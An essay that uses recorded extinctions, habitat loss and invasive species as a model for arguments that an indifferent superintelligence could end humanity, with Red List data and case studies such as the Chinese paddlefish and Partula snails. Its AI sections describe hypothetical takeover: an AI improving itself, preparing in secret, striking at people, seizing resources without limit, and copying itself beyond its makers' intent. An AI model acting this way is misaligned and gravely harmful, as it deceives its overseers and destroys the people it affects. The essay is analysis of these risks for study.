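# Extinction as a side effect: habitat destruction as a model for the danger from indifferent AI

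## The argument that indifference is enough

People have driven many species extinct, often without meaning to, by clearing, draining, farming or building over the places where they lived. Some writers on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) argue that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, could end humanity in much the same way. In their view, it would only have to put the Earth's land, energy and materials to some other use and care too little about people to leave them what they need, even if it never hated or fought them.

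In October 2015 the physicist Stephen Hawking answered questions from Reddit users, including a teacher whose classes kept bringing up the Terminator films. "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence," Hawking replied, in the text reproduced in Tegmark (2015), *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*. Someone in charge of a hydroelectric project need not hate ants, he said, but if there is an anthill in the area to be flooded, that is too bad for the ants. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used the same example that month in an interview, Scientific American's *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*. In his version the manager discovers the anthill just before turning the water on and goes ahead anyway.

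The story shows very well that harm can happen without ill will, but it is a weaker illustration of extinction. One colony drowns, and the species survives in the next valley. To wipe out the ants, the water would have to reach everywhere ants can live.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had already made the point more starkly in a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you," he wrote, but you are made of atoms that it can use for something else (Yudkowsky, 2008). Here people are the raw material, so the closest analogy is hunting or logging rather than flooding a valley. The philosopher Nick Bostrom combines this idea with habitat destruction in his example of an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It would have a use for the material in "our bodies, our homes and our food", as the Oxford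 Martin School quotes him. An AI with no use for human bodies could still take the homes and the food, so the habitat version assumes less than the atoms version.

The ecological wording comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom sketches a takeover in which an AI learns to improve itself, surpasses its makers, prepares in secret and finally acts in the open. The open phase might start with a "strike" that kills everyone and disables any machines able to resist. But if the AI is sure that people cannot interfere, it may not target them at all. Bostrom writes that "our demise may instead result from the habitat destruction that ensues" when the AI starts to build. As an illustration, he imagines tiny self-assembling factories covering the whole surface of the planet, perhaps within days or weeks, with solar panels, nuclear reactors, supercomputers and rocket launchers. These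 details matter less than the reason the AI ignores people, which is that it has nothing to fear from them. A less confident AI might strike first. Yudkowsky also allows for both routes. According to Briefly's *Forget woke chatbots*, he said on a podcast that something very powerful and indifferent to you tends to wipe you out "on purpose or as a side effect".

### The second-species argument, with and without a contest

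Other writers compare AI with a new species in more general terms. They argue that AI more capable than people would be to people what people are to other animals. Richard Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, named this the "second species" argument and broke it into four claims: that people will build superintelligent AIs, that these will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals, that the goals will conflict with human ones, and that the AIs will therefore gain control of humanity's future. He concludes that humanity would become the second most powerful "species" on Earth and lose the ability to create a worthwhile future, though many people could still stay alive.

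The same goes for the "gorilla problem", which the computer scientist Stuart Russell described in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. The problem is whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world that contains much more intelligent machines. Russell told the NZ Herald that gorillas have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". Gorillas still exist, but they depend on humans.

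Joe Carlsmith (2024), in the opening essay of his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, reduces the argument to a single premise. AGIs (artificial general intelligences, systems able to do the full range of human mental work) would be like a second advanced species, more powerful than humans. He concludes, "That's scary." Carlsmith likes this as a prompt to intuition but calls it "very far from airtight logic", partly because humans get to build this second species. He also notes that it draws on a narrative of conflict between species, with the newcomers cast as competitors.

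AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (Grace, Young and Hart, 2024) collects other versions of this comparison between AI and a second species. In one, Bostrom asks why the chimpanzees never flicked humanity's off switch, and answers that people are an intelligent adversary who can anticipate threats. In another, Sam Altman of OpenAI reasons that two species will have conflict if both want to be dominant and only one can be.

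The habitat version of the argument involves no contest. The engineer and the ants both have a use for the valley floor, but she is not trying to beat them, and she makes her plans without considering what they might do. This changes which objections apply. A biologist who questioned Hawking pointed out that species compete because billions of years of selection have shaped them to reproduce, and that there are no grounds to expect an AI to be interested in reproducing. Hawking granted that a designed AI could in principle have any goals, but answered that it would probably still seek resources as a step towards them, which could cause problems for the humans whose resources it took. The biologist's point is a good objection in the case of an AI with an urge to spread, but it doesn't apply to an AI that needs the valley for something else.

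AI Impacts lists further objections to the general argument. Elephants are much more intelligent than moths but do not obviously dominate them. A calculator is better than any human at arithmetic. Human dominance may owe more to culture and stored knowledge than to individual brains. These objections question whether greater intelligence leads to dominance, but a flood can destroy a habitat without any intelligence. The habitat argument depends on how much of the Earth the AI's projects alter and whether anyone can stop them. Intelligence matters as a means to large-scale change that no one can stop, and it makes no difference whether an AI achieves this through one brilliant mind or a large stock of shared knowledge.

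### Hostility, rivalry, indifference and near-indifference

The word "compete" can mislead here, because most readers take it to mean a fight, while an ecologist may say that two trees compete for light. In *Facing AI extinction*, David Krueger (2023) writes that human cognitive abilities let people "outcompete other species for resources", which led to many extinctions, and that AI systems could likewise deprive people of what they need to survive.

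Hostility means wanting a being dead or gone as an end in itself, or because one sees it as a pest or an enemy. Someone who poisons the ants in their kitchen is hostile to them.

Rivalry means treating another being as an opponent to beat or disable, as when a supermarket cuts its prices to drive the shop across the road out of business. Two households that share a water main are not rivals just because they use the same resource.

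Indifference means giving a being's survival no weight, for or against, when choosing what to do. A contractor who lays a car park without thinking about the beetles in the soil is indifferent to them.

Near-indifference means giving others' survival a very small positive weight. For example, a gardener might leave a hedge untrimmed for two weeks because a bird is nesting in it, but would rip the hedge out to make room for a new kitchen.

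Much of how humans treat other species looks like near-indifference. *Would contact with extraterrestrials benefit or harm humanity?* (2011) uses human-caused extinctions as a model for what aliens might do to people. It notes that humanity would generally prefer not to cause extinctions but often puts other matters first, and that in many cases people may not have known a species existed until it was gone. Hawking's engineer could be either indifferent or nearly so. If five minutes with a spade would have moved the anthill, a nearly indifferent engineer might have moved it, but a strictly indifferent one would not.

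Indifference is also different from ignorance. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016), a survey of the debate over superintelligence, reports that theorists in that debate worry about indifference rather than malevolence. But it stretches the word to cover a well-meaning AI that does not know what people value, and so decides that the best thing for everyone is a permanent supply of hallucinogenic drugs. Such an AI gives weight to people's interests but misjudges them, which is a separate problem. An AI could also understand people thoroughly and give their interests no weight. Carlsmith recalls Timothy Treadwell, who spent thirteen summers among grizzly bears in Alaska before one of them killed and ate him and his girlfriend. The director Werner Herzog, who made a film about Treadwell, saw in the bears' faces only "a half-bored interest in food". Carlsmith expects AIs, unlike the bears,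 to understand the people in front of them, but understanding alone would not make an AI give weight to their interests.

### Why expect indifference, and why expect resource use

Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) states two theses that support the argument. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to achieve ends. A machine could have a great deal of that skill and use it only to count the grains of sand on Boracay or calculate digits of pi, and getting better at planning would not make it care about people.

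Some philosophers doubt this because they think a clever enough mind would discover moral truths and act on them. Bostrom replies that a machine might be superb at planning and still lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp such truths. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) argues that even if moral truths exist and a superintelligence would obey them, humanity's survival would depend on what those truths are. If the correct morality consists of maximising pleasure, a superintelligence that followed it would destroy humanity, presumably because the same matter could yield more pleasure if arranged differently.

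The orthogonality thesis, if it is right, establishes only that nearly any pairing of goal and intelligence is logically possible. Bostrom is clear that this does not make every pairing easy to build, though he adds that a simple goal such as calculating pi would be easier to give a machine than human-like values. He wrote that in 2012, before companies began training AI on enormous quantities of human writing. The claim that people are likely to build an indifferent superintelligence needs evidence beyond the argument that one could exist.

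The other thesis, instrumental convergence, is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate aims because these improve the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Such aims include staying in existence, improving technology and acquiring resources. The last is relevant here because, with mature technology, space, matter and energy can serve almost any purpose.

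An AI with a limited goal may still keep acquiring resources. Bostrom imagines an AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it uses spare resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each check is less useful than the one before, but as long as checking sacrifices nothing the AI cares about and no other action promises more, it keeps checking and acquiring what it needs for further tests. Bostrom's argument for unlimited acquisition applies to an AI with mature technology and no rivals of similar power. An AI without easy ways to gather and convert resources may find expansion not worth the effort. One that faces others of similar power may find the resources already taken, or have strategic reasons to hold back that nobody yet understands well.

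*Superintelligence* combines the two theses with the claim that the first superintelligence might gain a decisive lead. Its goals could easily have nothing to do with people, and it would probably have reason to acquire unlimited resources. Since people are made of useful resources and depend on many more nearby, human extinction could easily follow. Bostrom concedes that this reasoning leaves questions open, chiefly whether the builders could stop the AI from gaining that lead or give it goals that would benefit people.

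### The four premises

Without any contest in it, the argument rests on four premises.

1. *AI comes to use resources on a vast scale.* For this to be true, AI systems must have goals, or serve owners with goals, that more land, energy and material would always advance. They must also be able to build at that scale without running into limits of money, labour, technology or law. "Vast" here means large beside the surface or atmosphere of the Earth. A great many data centres would not qualify.

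2. *This removes conditions people need.* The AI's projects must take or spoil the particular things that keep people alive, such as farmland, fresh water, breathable air and a tolerable temperature. They must also do it nearly everywhere, because a species that keeps a refuge can survive the loss of the rest. Building in deserts or in space might do people no harm at all.

3. *The AI gives people too little weight to spare them.* Whether a weight is too little depends on the price. Suppose that keeping people alive would cost an AI one millionth of all the resources it will ever have. An indifferent AI will not pay even that. A nearly indifferent AI will pay if it values human survival at more than a millionth of its resources, and otherwise will not.

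4. *People cannot stop it.* From the first factory to the last field, there must be no point at which people could switch the systems off, win a fight, strike a bargain or pass and enforce a law that protects what they live on. Nor must they be able to shelter from the effects.

The orthogonality thesis is about how much weight an AI gives to people, and instrumental convergence is about how it uses resources. Neither thesis addresses how much industry there can be on Earth before people start to die from it, or whether people could intervene, which are questions about physics, ecology and power.

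*Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) sets out a similar chain in four steps: the goals people specify are imperfect, pursuing them gives an AI reason to disrupt the environment, people depend on that environment, and attempts to restrict the AI fail. The argument is about the extreme case, where a goal is pursued to the limit. The paper's hypothesis is that virtually any goal pursued that far would end in human extinction, but it explicitly does not predict that this will happen or judge whether the hypothesis is true. It adds that people's likely objections might give an AI a reason to kill them first. An AI that did this would be treating people as opponents, even though the chain began with indifference.

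How far past extinctions support this argument depends on whether resource use alone was enough to cause them, and on whether what holds for animals also holds for people facing AI. Hunters and imported animals destroyed some species, and people set out to exterminate others, so an extinction can't be assumed to be a side effect of resource use. People facing AI may also be in a different position from ants whose nest is flooded by a dam, since the ants did not design the engineer and cannot read the plans or take the company to court.

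## What caused recorded extinctions, and how often hostility played a part

Writers who compare AI with human-caused extinction usually assume that people wiped out other species without hating them, and that they did it mainly by taking land and resources. These assumptions need to be checked separately, because an extinction can fit the first without fitting the second. For example, when a rat from a sailing ship eats the last eggs of an island bird, the bird dies out even though nobody hated it or wanted its land.

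Nearly all the evidence comes from the Red List, in which the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) records specialists' assessments of each species' extinction risk and the threats it faces. The list covers extinctions since 1500, so it omits many earlier ones. Kowalewski, Nawrot and colleagues (2023), in *Marine conservation palaeobiology*, cite an estimate that prehistoric people may have driven as many as 2,000 bird species extinct on the tropical islands of the Pacific.

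The record is incomplete for recent centuries too. Specialists have formally assessed only about 7.5% of known plant and animal species, according to Mongabay's *A slowdown, not salvation* (2025). Snails leave shells behind, so biologists can search museum collections for species that have since vanished. Gerlach's *Extinction accounts* (2026) reports that these searches find at least twice as many probable mollusc extinctions as the Red List contains. Red List percentages therefore describe only the extinctions that people noticed, and people notice birds and mammals more readily than beetles.

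### Mostly islands, often introduced animals

In October 2025 the biologists Kristen Saban and John Wiens published the first study of the rates, patterns and causes of recent extinctions across plants and animals together. They examined 912 species lost over the past 500 years, in a dataset of almost two million species. They compared the causes of those losses with the threats to living species, using IUCN threat levels for 163,000 of them. Past causes and present threats differed so much that Saban called past extinctions "weak and unreliable predictors" of present risk (Stolte, 2025, *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows*).

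Nearly two thirds of the 912 species lived only on islands, and the Hawaiian Islands alone account for almost a quarter of the island losses, Mongabay reports. The leading cause on islands was invasive species, which people move to a new place where they harm native ones. Rats, pigs and goats did much of the damage. On continents the leading cause was habitat loss, and three quarters of the extinctions were in rivers and lakes. Hawking's example of a hydroelectric dam therefore fits the continental record well, although the species most at risk from a dam would live in the river rather than in an anthill on the bank.

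Islands make up under 7% of the world's land and hold about a fifth of its species, but they account for most known extinctions. *Scientists' warning* (Fernández-Palacios, Kreft and colleagues, 2021) puts their share at 75%, which is even higher than Saban and Wiens's figure. Many island species have small populations and have lost the defences their mainland ancestors had. A companion study, *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated* (Wiens and Saban, 2025), found the same pattern among genera, which are groups of closely related species. Of 102 genera that have died out since 1500, 76% lived only on islands. Wiens and Saban warn against projecting these losses onto the mainland, where overexploitation and habitat loss matter at least as much as invasive species.

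*Extinctions and Optimism* (Anthony, 2025) reports the researchers' estimate that habitat loss and invasive species account for more than two thirds of all 912 extinctions, which leaves less than a third for hunting, fishing, pollution and everything else. The estimate doesn't give separate figures for habitat loss and invasive species. Wiens gave no percentage either, but he told Stolte that most extinct species are molluscs and vertebrates that invasive species wiped out on islands. If he is right, land use did not cause most extinctions of the past five centuries.

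### Why the counts disagree

Four months later, Kelvin Peh and Zoe Bird of the University of Southampton published figures that seem to contradict him. *The Link Between Invasive Alien Species and Extinction* (Peh and Bird, 2026) covers all 981 animal and plant species that the Red List classed in October 2023 as extinct or as surviving only in captivity. Peh and Bird attribute 9% of the losses to invasive species alone and 66% to factors that did not include invasive species. The rest had several causes, and an invasive species was certainly (13%), likely (10%) or possibly (3%) one of them.

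The 66% looks like a remainder, not the share of extinctions that hunting, farming and building caused. Peh and Bird first picked out the 338 species whose Red List entries linked them to an invasive species, which leaves 643, or 66% of 981. Those 643 would include every species whose cause of extinction is unknown, such as a snail that biologists know only from a few old shells, as well as, say, a fish that lost its only spring to a pumping station.

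The cause is probably unknown for many of the species. Peh and Bird cite an estimate that biologists know the cause of only about a quarter of extinctions. That can't be exactly right for their own 981 species, since more than a third have at least a suspected cause, but even a much smaller share of unknown causes would change the result. If half the species had no known or suspected cause, the 338 linked to invasive species would make up about 69% of the rest, instead of 34% of the whole list.

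The choice between counting sole causes and counting contributing causes matters just as much, because a bird species wiped out by three causes together would be left out of the first count and included three times in the second. Where invasive species were one of several causes, the most common other cause was what the Red List calls biological resource use, which includes both hunting and logging. Agriculture came next, followed by changes to natural systems such as waterways. These causes also reinforce each other. Clearing a forest removes the places where native animals could hide from an introduced cat, and the cat may then kill the rest of a population that the clearing had already reduced. CREAF (2026), an ecological research centre in Catalonia, lists invasive species, forest clearing and domestic animals among the main causes of island extinctions.

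Researchers have argued for two decades about what caused recorded extinctions. Peh and Bird describe a dispute in the mid-2000s in which one team linked 2% of extinctions to invasive species. A second team examined the causes species by species in the same data and got a figure more than ten times as high.

Two older studies used narrower sets of species and also give figures for hunting and farming. Leclerc, Courchamp and Bellard (2018), in *Insular threat associations within taxa worldwide*, studied only island species. They linked each extinct species to every threat that contributed to its loss, then calculated each threat's share of the links. Szabo, Khwaja and colleagues (2012), in *Global Patterns and Drivers of Avian Extinctions*, studied only birds. For each lost species, they counted the threats they judged to have caused most of the decline and those they judged to have caused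 between 10% and 49% of it.

| Study | Extinctions covered | Percentages are shares of | Invasive species | Hunting and other exploitation | Farming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peh and Bird | 981 animals and plants | all species | 9% alone, 34% in any certain or suspected role | no figure | no figure |
| Leclerc and colleagues | 249 island species | links between species and threats | 50.2% | 24.1% | 12.6% |
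| Szabo and colleagues | 141 bird species | all species, with overlaps | 58.2% | 52.4% | 14.9% |

The island figures are shares of the lines in the network, and a species with two threats has two lines, so the figures need converting to shares of species before they can be compared with the others. There were 382 lines for 249 species, and half of the lines, about 192, led to invasive species. No species can have more than one line to the same threat, so invasive species had a part in roughly 77% of these extinctions. The same calculation gives about 37% for exploitation and 19% for cultivation. A reader could therefore see the share of extinctions due to invasive species given as 9%, 34%, 50% or 77%, all taken from the Red List.

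The farming column covers only part of land use. Leclerc and colleagues treat urbanisation and habitat modification as separate threats, but found that they played only a minor part in the island extinctions, so adding them would not bring land use level with invasive species. Logging is hard to classify, because it exploits the trees and also destroys the habitat of everything that lives in them.

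The leading cause of bird extinctions was farming on continents, hunting on islands close to continents, and invasive species on oceanic islands, which had never been joined to a mainland. Nearly four fifths of the extinct bird species came from oceanic islands, so invasive species were the leading cause overall. Szabo and colleagues also studied 138 lost subspecies, a larger share of which had lived on continents. Farming contributed to 31.9% of these 138 losses and hunting to 18.8%. Some of the causes are guesses, especially for older extinctions, where the researchers inferred the cause from the order of events or from what was killing other species in the same place.

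Together, these studies suggest that invasive species were a cause of most island extinctions whose causes are known. Most recorded extinctions happened on islands, so the same is probably true of the whole record. Peh and Bird's 66% would contradict this only if most of those species turned out to have known causes.

Few of the extinctions in the bird study fit the popular picture of a superior newcomer outcompeting the natives. Of the lost species and subspecies that invasive animals and plants had harmed, 117 suffered from predation, 31 from damage to their habitat, 29 from disease and six from competition. Extinctions through competition may take longer to show up, as Peh and Bird point out, and introduced plants do displace native ones without driving them extinct.

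### What threatens species now

The ranking changes for species that are still alive. In 2019 IPBES, an intergovernmental body that assesses the state of nature, ranked changes in land and sea use first among the causes of nature's decline, followed by direct exploitation, climate change, pollution and invasive species. *Ongoing over-exploitation and delayed responses to environmental change* also ranks land-use change first for land and fresh water, with climate change behind both land use and exploitation for now. In 2022 Pedro Jaureguiberry and colleagues combined many earlier comparisons and reached a similar result, although pollution came third in their ranking. In the oceans, they found that exploitation and climate change mattered most.

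These rankings cover all kinds of decline, including shrinking populations of common animals, so they do not rank the causes of extinction. Red List figures for land vertebrates come closer. Eyres, Ball and colleagues (2025), in *LIFE*, report that agriculture threatens 70% of species and logging 46%. The percentages presumably refer to species already at risk, because the Red List does not class most land vertebrates as threatened. They overlap because loggers often open up forest that farmers then clear.

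Even on islands, invasive species are no longer the leading threat. Among 4,127 threatened island species, Leclerc and colleagues found that exploitation accounted for 22.4% of the links between species and threats, cultivation for 22.3% and invasive species for 16.0%. Pollution had contributed to only two of the extinctions in their data but affected 372 of the threatened species. Threatened species faced 2.6 threats on average, compared with 1.5 for extinct species.

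They offer two explanations for the difference. One is that old records are incomplete. For a bird that vanished in 1780, somebody may have written down only the most likely cause. The other is that the species least able to cope with rats and cats have already gone extinct, so most of the survivors can live with rats but still need a forest.

The evidence that the causes of extinction have shifted over time is stronger than the evidence for exactly how much. Mongabay reports that Saban and Wiens found that extinctions from habitat loss have increased, while those from overharvesting and invasive species have fallen. They also found that extinction rates for plants, land vertebrates and arthropods (insects, spiders, crustaceans and their relatives) peaked about a century ago. Wiens partly credits conservation for the decline since then.

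Szabo and colleagues also found that island bird extinctions began falling in the early twentieth century, but in their count, extinctions on continents increased enough to raise the total again after about 1950. They included subspecies and birds that are probably but not certainly extinct, which may explain some of the disagreement. Both teams agree that the danger is moving from islands to continents, where habitat loss is the main cause.

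Writers on AI can defensibly say that land use threatens more species than anything else, but it is harder to defend the claim that it has caused the most extinctions. People have significantly altered about 75% of the world's land, according to *What is the evidence on indirect drivers of biodiversity loss worldwide?*, and around a million species are now at risk, yet the Red List contains fewer than a thousand extinctions. The gap is partly due to poor coverage and to the time a species can take to die out after losing its habitat.

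### Pests, prey and bystanders

Red List categories describe what killed a species but mostly leave out people's motives. The list has a code for persecution, but it falls under hunting, along with killing for meat or fur, and headline figures combine them. The hunting figures are therefore a rough upper limit on how often hostility played a part. Hunting contributed to about half of all bird extinctions, but most of the people who hunted island birds wanted to eat them, so the share involving hostility must be far lower.

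The clearest case of hostility is the thylacine, a striped, dog-like marsupial from Tasmania. Farmers blamed it for killing sheep. A land company began paying for dead thylacines in 1830, and the Tasmanian government paid bounties on more than 2,000 from 1888 to 1909. The last known thylacine died in a Hobart zoo in 1936. Hostility was not the only cause even in this case, since settlers also cleared land and brought dogs, and disease may have spread among the survivors.

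The Falkland Islands wolf was the islands' only native land mammal. It was so unafraid of people that Charles Darwin, who saw it in the 1830s, predicted its extinction. Fur traders killed many for their pelts, and sheep farmers poisoned the rest until the species died out in 1876. Only the farmers were hostile in the sense of wanting to get rid of a pest.

In both cases the hostility began with land use. Nobody on Tasmania offered bounties for thylacines until sheep were grazing on the animals' hunting grounds.

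People killed some other species for their bodies. The great auk, a flightless seabird of the North Atlantic, supplied sailors with meat and later merchants with feathers and oil. As it became rare, collectors paid for skins and eggs, and in 1844 hunters killed the last known breeding pair on an islet off Iceland. Szabo and colleagues date the extinction to 1852, among the first they record for a continental bird.

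Steller's sea cow, a relative of the dugong that grew to about eight metres, was extinct 27 years after Europeans first described it in the Bering Sea in 1741. Fur hunters killed it for food on their way to richer hunting grounds. Some biologists suspect that a side effect of the fur hunting also contributed. The hunters killed the sea otters that ate sea urchins, and the urchins may then have stripped the kelp that the sea cows ate.

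Killing for use involves no hatred, but it differs from the indifference that drowns an anthill, because the hunters were looking for great auks. The AI equivalent is Yudkowsky's machine that has a use for people's atoms. The difference affects the strength of the historical claim. Taking land and resources played a part in a large share of bird extinctions, perhaps more than half, if "resource extraction" includes hunting and fishing, but the great auk does not support a claim about habitat destruction alone.

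Some species went extinct as a side effect of human activity. A dam cut the Chinese paddlefish off from its spawning grounds, and perhaps 300 species of small fish called cichlids disappeared from Lake Victoria after people introduced the Nile perch. Peh and Bird note that overfishing and nutrient pollution made the cichlid losses worse. The best-documented case is the *Partula* tree snails of French Polynesia, which biologists watched go extinct.

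The giant African snail had become an agricultural pest on Tahiti, and in 1974 people introduced a predator, the rosy wolfsnail, to control it. They introduced the wolfsnail to Moorea in 1977. Nobody monitored either introduction. When biologists surveyed Moorea in 1982, the wolfsnail had spread widely, and in the areas it had reached they found only small numbers of a single species of *Partula* snail.

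According to Gerlach, a wolfsnail eats about 45 to 52 snails the size of the native *Partula* in a year, following their slime trails along the ground and up trees. The *Partula* snails could not keep up because they had evolved without any known predator and give birth to only 4 to 41 young a year, depending on the species. Within a decade, at least 75% of the tree snail species in the Society Islands, the group that includes Tahiti, had disappeared from the wild. Peh and Bird say 51 species were lost, but Gerlach counts 51 *Partula* species in those islands in total, including the survivors.

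People had been killing these snails for necklaces and research long before that. A necklace took about 250 shells, and in 1937 a visiting scientist noted that collectors on one island were shipping them by the tens of thousands. The biologist Henry Crampton took some 400,000 for research. The shell trade may have thinned out the snails on that island, but it took only adults, and *Partula* remained abundant elsewhere through a century of deliberate collecting. The wolfsnail, which nobody had introduced to kill *Partula*, ended that abundance within ten years.

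The giant African snail, the intended target, survived. Molluscs make up 51% of the 84 extinctions that Peh and Bird attribute to invasive species alone, largely because of the wolfsnail.

No study cited here counts how many species people wiped out through hostility, but the kinds of species lost suggest that the number is small. Of 989 extinct species that Wiens and Saban drew from the Red List, 28% were snails and slugs, 17% were vascular plants (flowering plants, conifers, ferns and their relatives), 17% were birds, 10% were ray-finned fish and 9% were mammals. Governments put bounties on wolves and thylacines because farmers knew and resented them, but hardly anyone could have named most of the lost snails or wanted them dead. The claim that people caused these extinctions without hostility is therefore well supported, apart from a few large predators and supposed pests.

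On continents, humans have driven species extinct mostly through land use, which is also the main threat to species now at risk. It is doubtful that land use caused most of all recorded extinctions since 1500, and it probably did not cause most of those on oceanic islands.

### Harm by something let loose

Introduced predators support a somewhat different argument about AI from the one about habitat. A farm or a reservoir destroys only the ground it covers, so Hawking's ants survive in the next valley, but the wolfsnail spread to the next valley by itself. The people who released it took no land from *Partula* and had to supply only the first few snails. By the time anyone surveyed the damage, no one could remove the predator.

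An AI disaster would therefore not have to start with resource use on a vast scale. A company could release an AI for one job, as people released the wolfsnail, and the AI could then copy itself and do harm its makers never intended. An AI could also act like the people who released the snail, for example by releasing an engineered microbe to break down waste without considering what else the microbe would attack. Both scenarios depend heavily on the premise that people cannot stop the process once it is under way.

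The comparison is limited because the wolfsnail sought out other snails for food, whereas an AI might have no use for people at all. The wolfsnail's diet was also known. It belongs to a group of specialised snail-eaters that take most kinds of snail, so a biologist asked in 1974 could have warned of the danger to *Partula*. The snails had no way to object, whether the people who released the wolfsnail never asked or did not care about the answer.

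## How habitat loss ends a species, and which species survive it

The Chinese paddlefish fits Hawking's story about the hydroelectric engineer better than any ant species does. It lived in the Yangtze, grew to seven metres and hunted in muddy water with a sword-like snout that sensed the electrical activity of its prey. Adults swam upriver to spawn, and their young travelled downriver to feed.

In 1981 engineers dammed the Yangtze at Gezhouba, a little over a thousand miles from the sea. Main (2020), in *The Chinese paddlefish, one of world's largest fish, has gone extinct*, reports that the dam had no fish ladder or bypass, so it cut the paddlefish off from their only spawning grounds, which biologists had discovered just a few years earlier.

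The dam split the paddlefish population in two, according to Mongabay (2020). Upstream, the fish stopped reproducing, probably because they could no longer migrate. Downstream, their habitat deteriorated and they got tangled in nets set for other species. Zhang, Jarić and colleagues (2020), in *Extinction of one of the world's largest freshwater fishes*, analysed 210 sightings from 1981 to 2003. They estimated that the paddlefish had lost the ability to reproduce by 1993 and died out by 2005, or by 2010 at the latest. They surveyed the whole Yangtze basin in 2017 and 2018 and found 332 species of fish but no paddlefish. The IUCN declared the species extinct in July 2022 (Ludwig, 2023).

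Fishing had weakened the species before the dam went up. In the 1970s people caught about 25 tonnes of paddlefish a year. Females took 6 to 16 years to mature and weighed about 25 kg at maturity, according to *Chinese paddlefish*, a profile by IGB, a freshwater research institute in Berlin. The yearly catch therefore weighed as much as a thousand newly mature females. *Will the 10-year fishing ban save the Yangtze River?* reports that the river's total fish catch had also been falling since records began in 1954.

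China banned paddlefish fishing in 1983, as Dialogue Earth's *Yangtze sturgeon extinct in the wild* notes, but the decline continued. Fishing had removed adults that a healthy population could have replaced over time, and the dam then prevented the paddlefish from replacing them. A larger population cut off from its spawning grounds would have lasted longer, but it would still have died out when its last adults died.

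Nobody built the dam to get rid of the paddlefish, and the authorities made some effort to save it. They put it on the protected list in 1989, and biologists later tried to start a captive population. A female caught at Nanjing in 2002 died within a month. In 2003 the researchers tagged and released another, lost her signal within 12 hours, and never saw a living paddlefish again. Jarić told Mongabay that restoring migration and reducing accidental catches would probably have worked best in the 1970s, or the 1980s at the latest. This looks like near-indifference, with help arriving too late to do much good. China has run a dozen rescue programmes for the paddlefish and four other Yangtze fish, yet *Dams trigger exponential population declines of migratory fish* (Huang and Li, 2024) describes all five as on the verge of extinction after 40 years of effort.

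The Gezhouba Dam drove the Chinese paddlefish extinct even though the Yangtze stayed full of water. Unlike the ants in Hawking's example, the whole species depended on getting past one point in the river, and the dam blocked it.

### Why small, scattered populations die

Habitat loss usually happens piecemeal, without a single barrier like the Gezhouba Dam. Farmers clear a forest field by field, until the woodland animals live in scattered patches separated by open ground. There are fewer animals in total, and each patch holds only a few.

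Small populations are more likely to die out by chance, as Eyres and colleagues point out. If only four chicks survive in a patch one year, the chance that all are the same sex is one in eight. With forty chicks, it is practically zero. A storm or disease that would barely reduce a large population can also wipe out a small one.

Inbreeding makes this worse. After a few generations in an isolated patch, most available mates are relatives. Their young more often inherit the same harmful gene variant from both parents, so fewer survive, and the next generation has even fewer mates to choose from.

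Nearby animals would soon refill an empty area of continuous forest, but in a broken-up landscape they may never arrive. Ecologists have followed this process in the Glanville fritillary butterfly in Finland's Åland Islands. *Ecological and genetic basis of metapopulation persistence of the Glanville fritillary butterfly* describes 4,415 dry meadows, across an area of 50 by 70 km, where at least one of the butterfly's two food plants grows. The populations that surveyors detected averaged only eight groups of caterpillars, and most butterflies travel no more than two or three kilometres in their lives. A meadow that loses its butterflies therefore needs an occupied meadow close by if it is to be recolonised.

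The supply of colonists shrinks as more patches empty. *Evidence That Metapopulation Dynamics Maintain a Species' Range Limit* found that a coastal dune plant colonised fewer new patches where it was already scarce. In theory, the whole network probably collapses if the share of occupied patches falls below some threshold.

### How many species a smaller area can hold

Larger areas hold more species. Ecologists usually describe the relationship with the formula

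S = cA^z

where S is the number of species, A is the area, and c and z are constants estimated from surveys. The value of z determines how quickly the number of species rises with area, and many studies use about 0.25.

To predict extinctions, ecologists apply the formula to shrinking habitat. *Improving extinction projections across scales and habitats using the countryside species-area relationship* gives the share of species lost as 1 − ((A − a)/A)^z, where A is the original area and a is the area that people have converted. With z = 0.25, the formula predicts that about 16% of species eventually die out if people convert half the area, and about 44% if they convert 90%. Even if they convert 99%, it predicts that almost a third of the species survive.

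The ecologists Fangliang He and Stephen Hubbell objected to this method in *Species-area relationships always overestimate extinction rates from habitat loss* (2011). Someone surveying a forest can list a species after finding one member, but someone clearing the forest eliminates the species only by felling its last member, which nearly always takes a larger area. Hubbell told Scientific American, in *Hidden Assumption Inflates Species-Loss Predictions*, that the backward method assumes "any loss of population, regardless of how small, commits a species to extinction".

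Using data from mapped forest plots and the ranges of American songbirds and their relatives, He and Hubbell found that the method could overestimate losses by more than 160%. With an error that large, halving a habitat would remove about 6% of its species, not the predicted 16%. They also warned against complacency because habitat loss is a real and growing threat. Other researchers defended the backward method, and He and Hubbell replied in *Estimating extinction from species-area relationships*.

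The "always" in their title is wrong. Keil, Storch and Jetz (2015), in *On the decline of biodiversity due to area loss*, showed that the backward method can also underestimate losses, depending on where species live and which part of the area disappears. They simulated habitat loss for amphibians, birds and mammals in nine large regions on four continents. When habitat shrank from the edges inwards, species disappeared almost in proportion to area. Destruction that spread outwards from the centre eliminated fewer species, and randomly scattered destruction eliminated the fewest. The 16% in the example above could therefore be much too high or much too low, depending on which half of the habitat people take.

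He and Hubbell's alternative counts a species as lost only when people have converted its entire range. *Species Extinction Curves Under Emergent Spatiotemporal Land‐Use Processes* cites an argument by Rybicki and Hanski that this may underestimate the risk, because a species can die out while some of its habitat remains.

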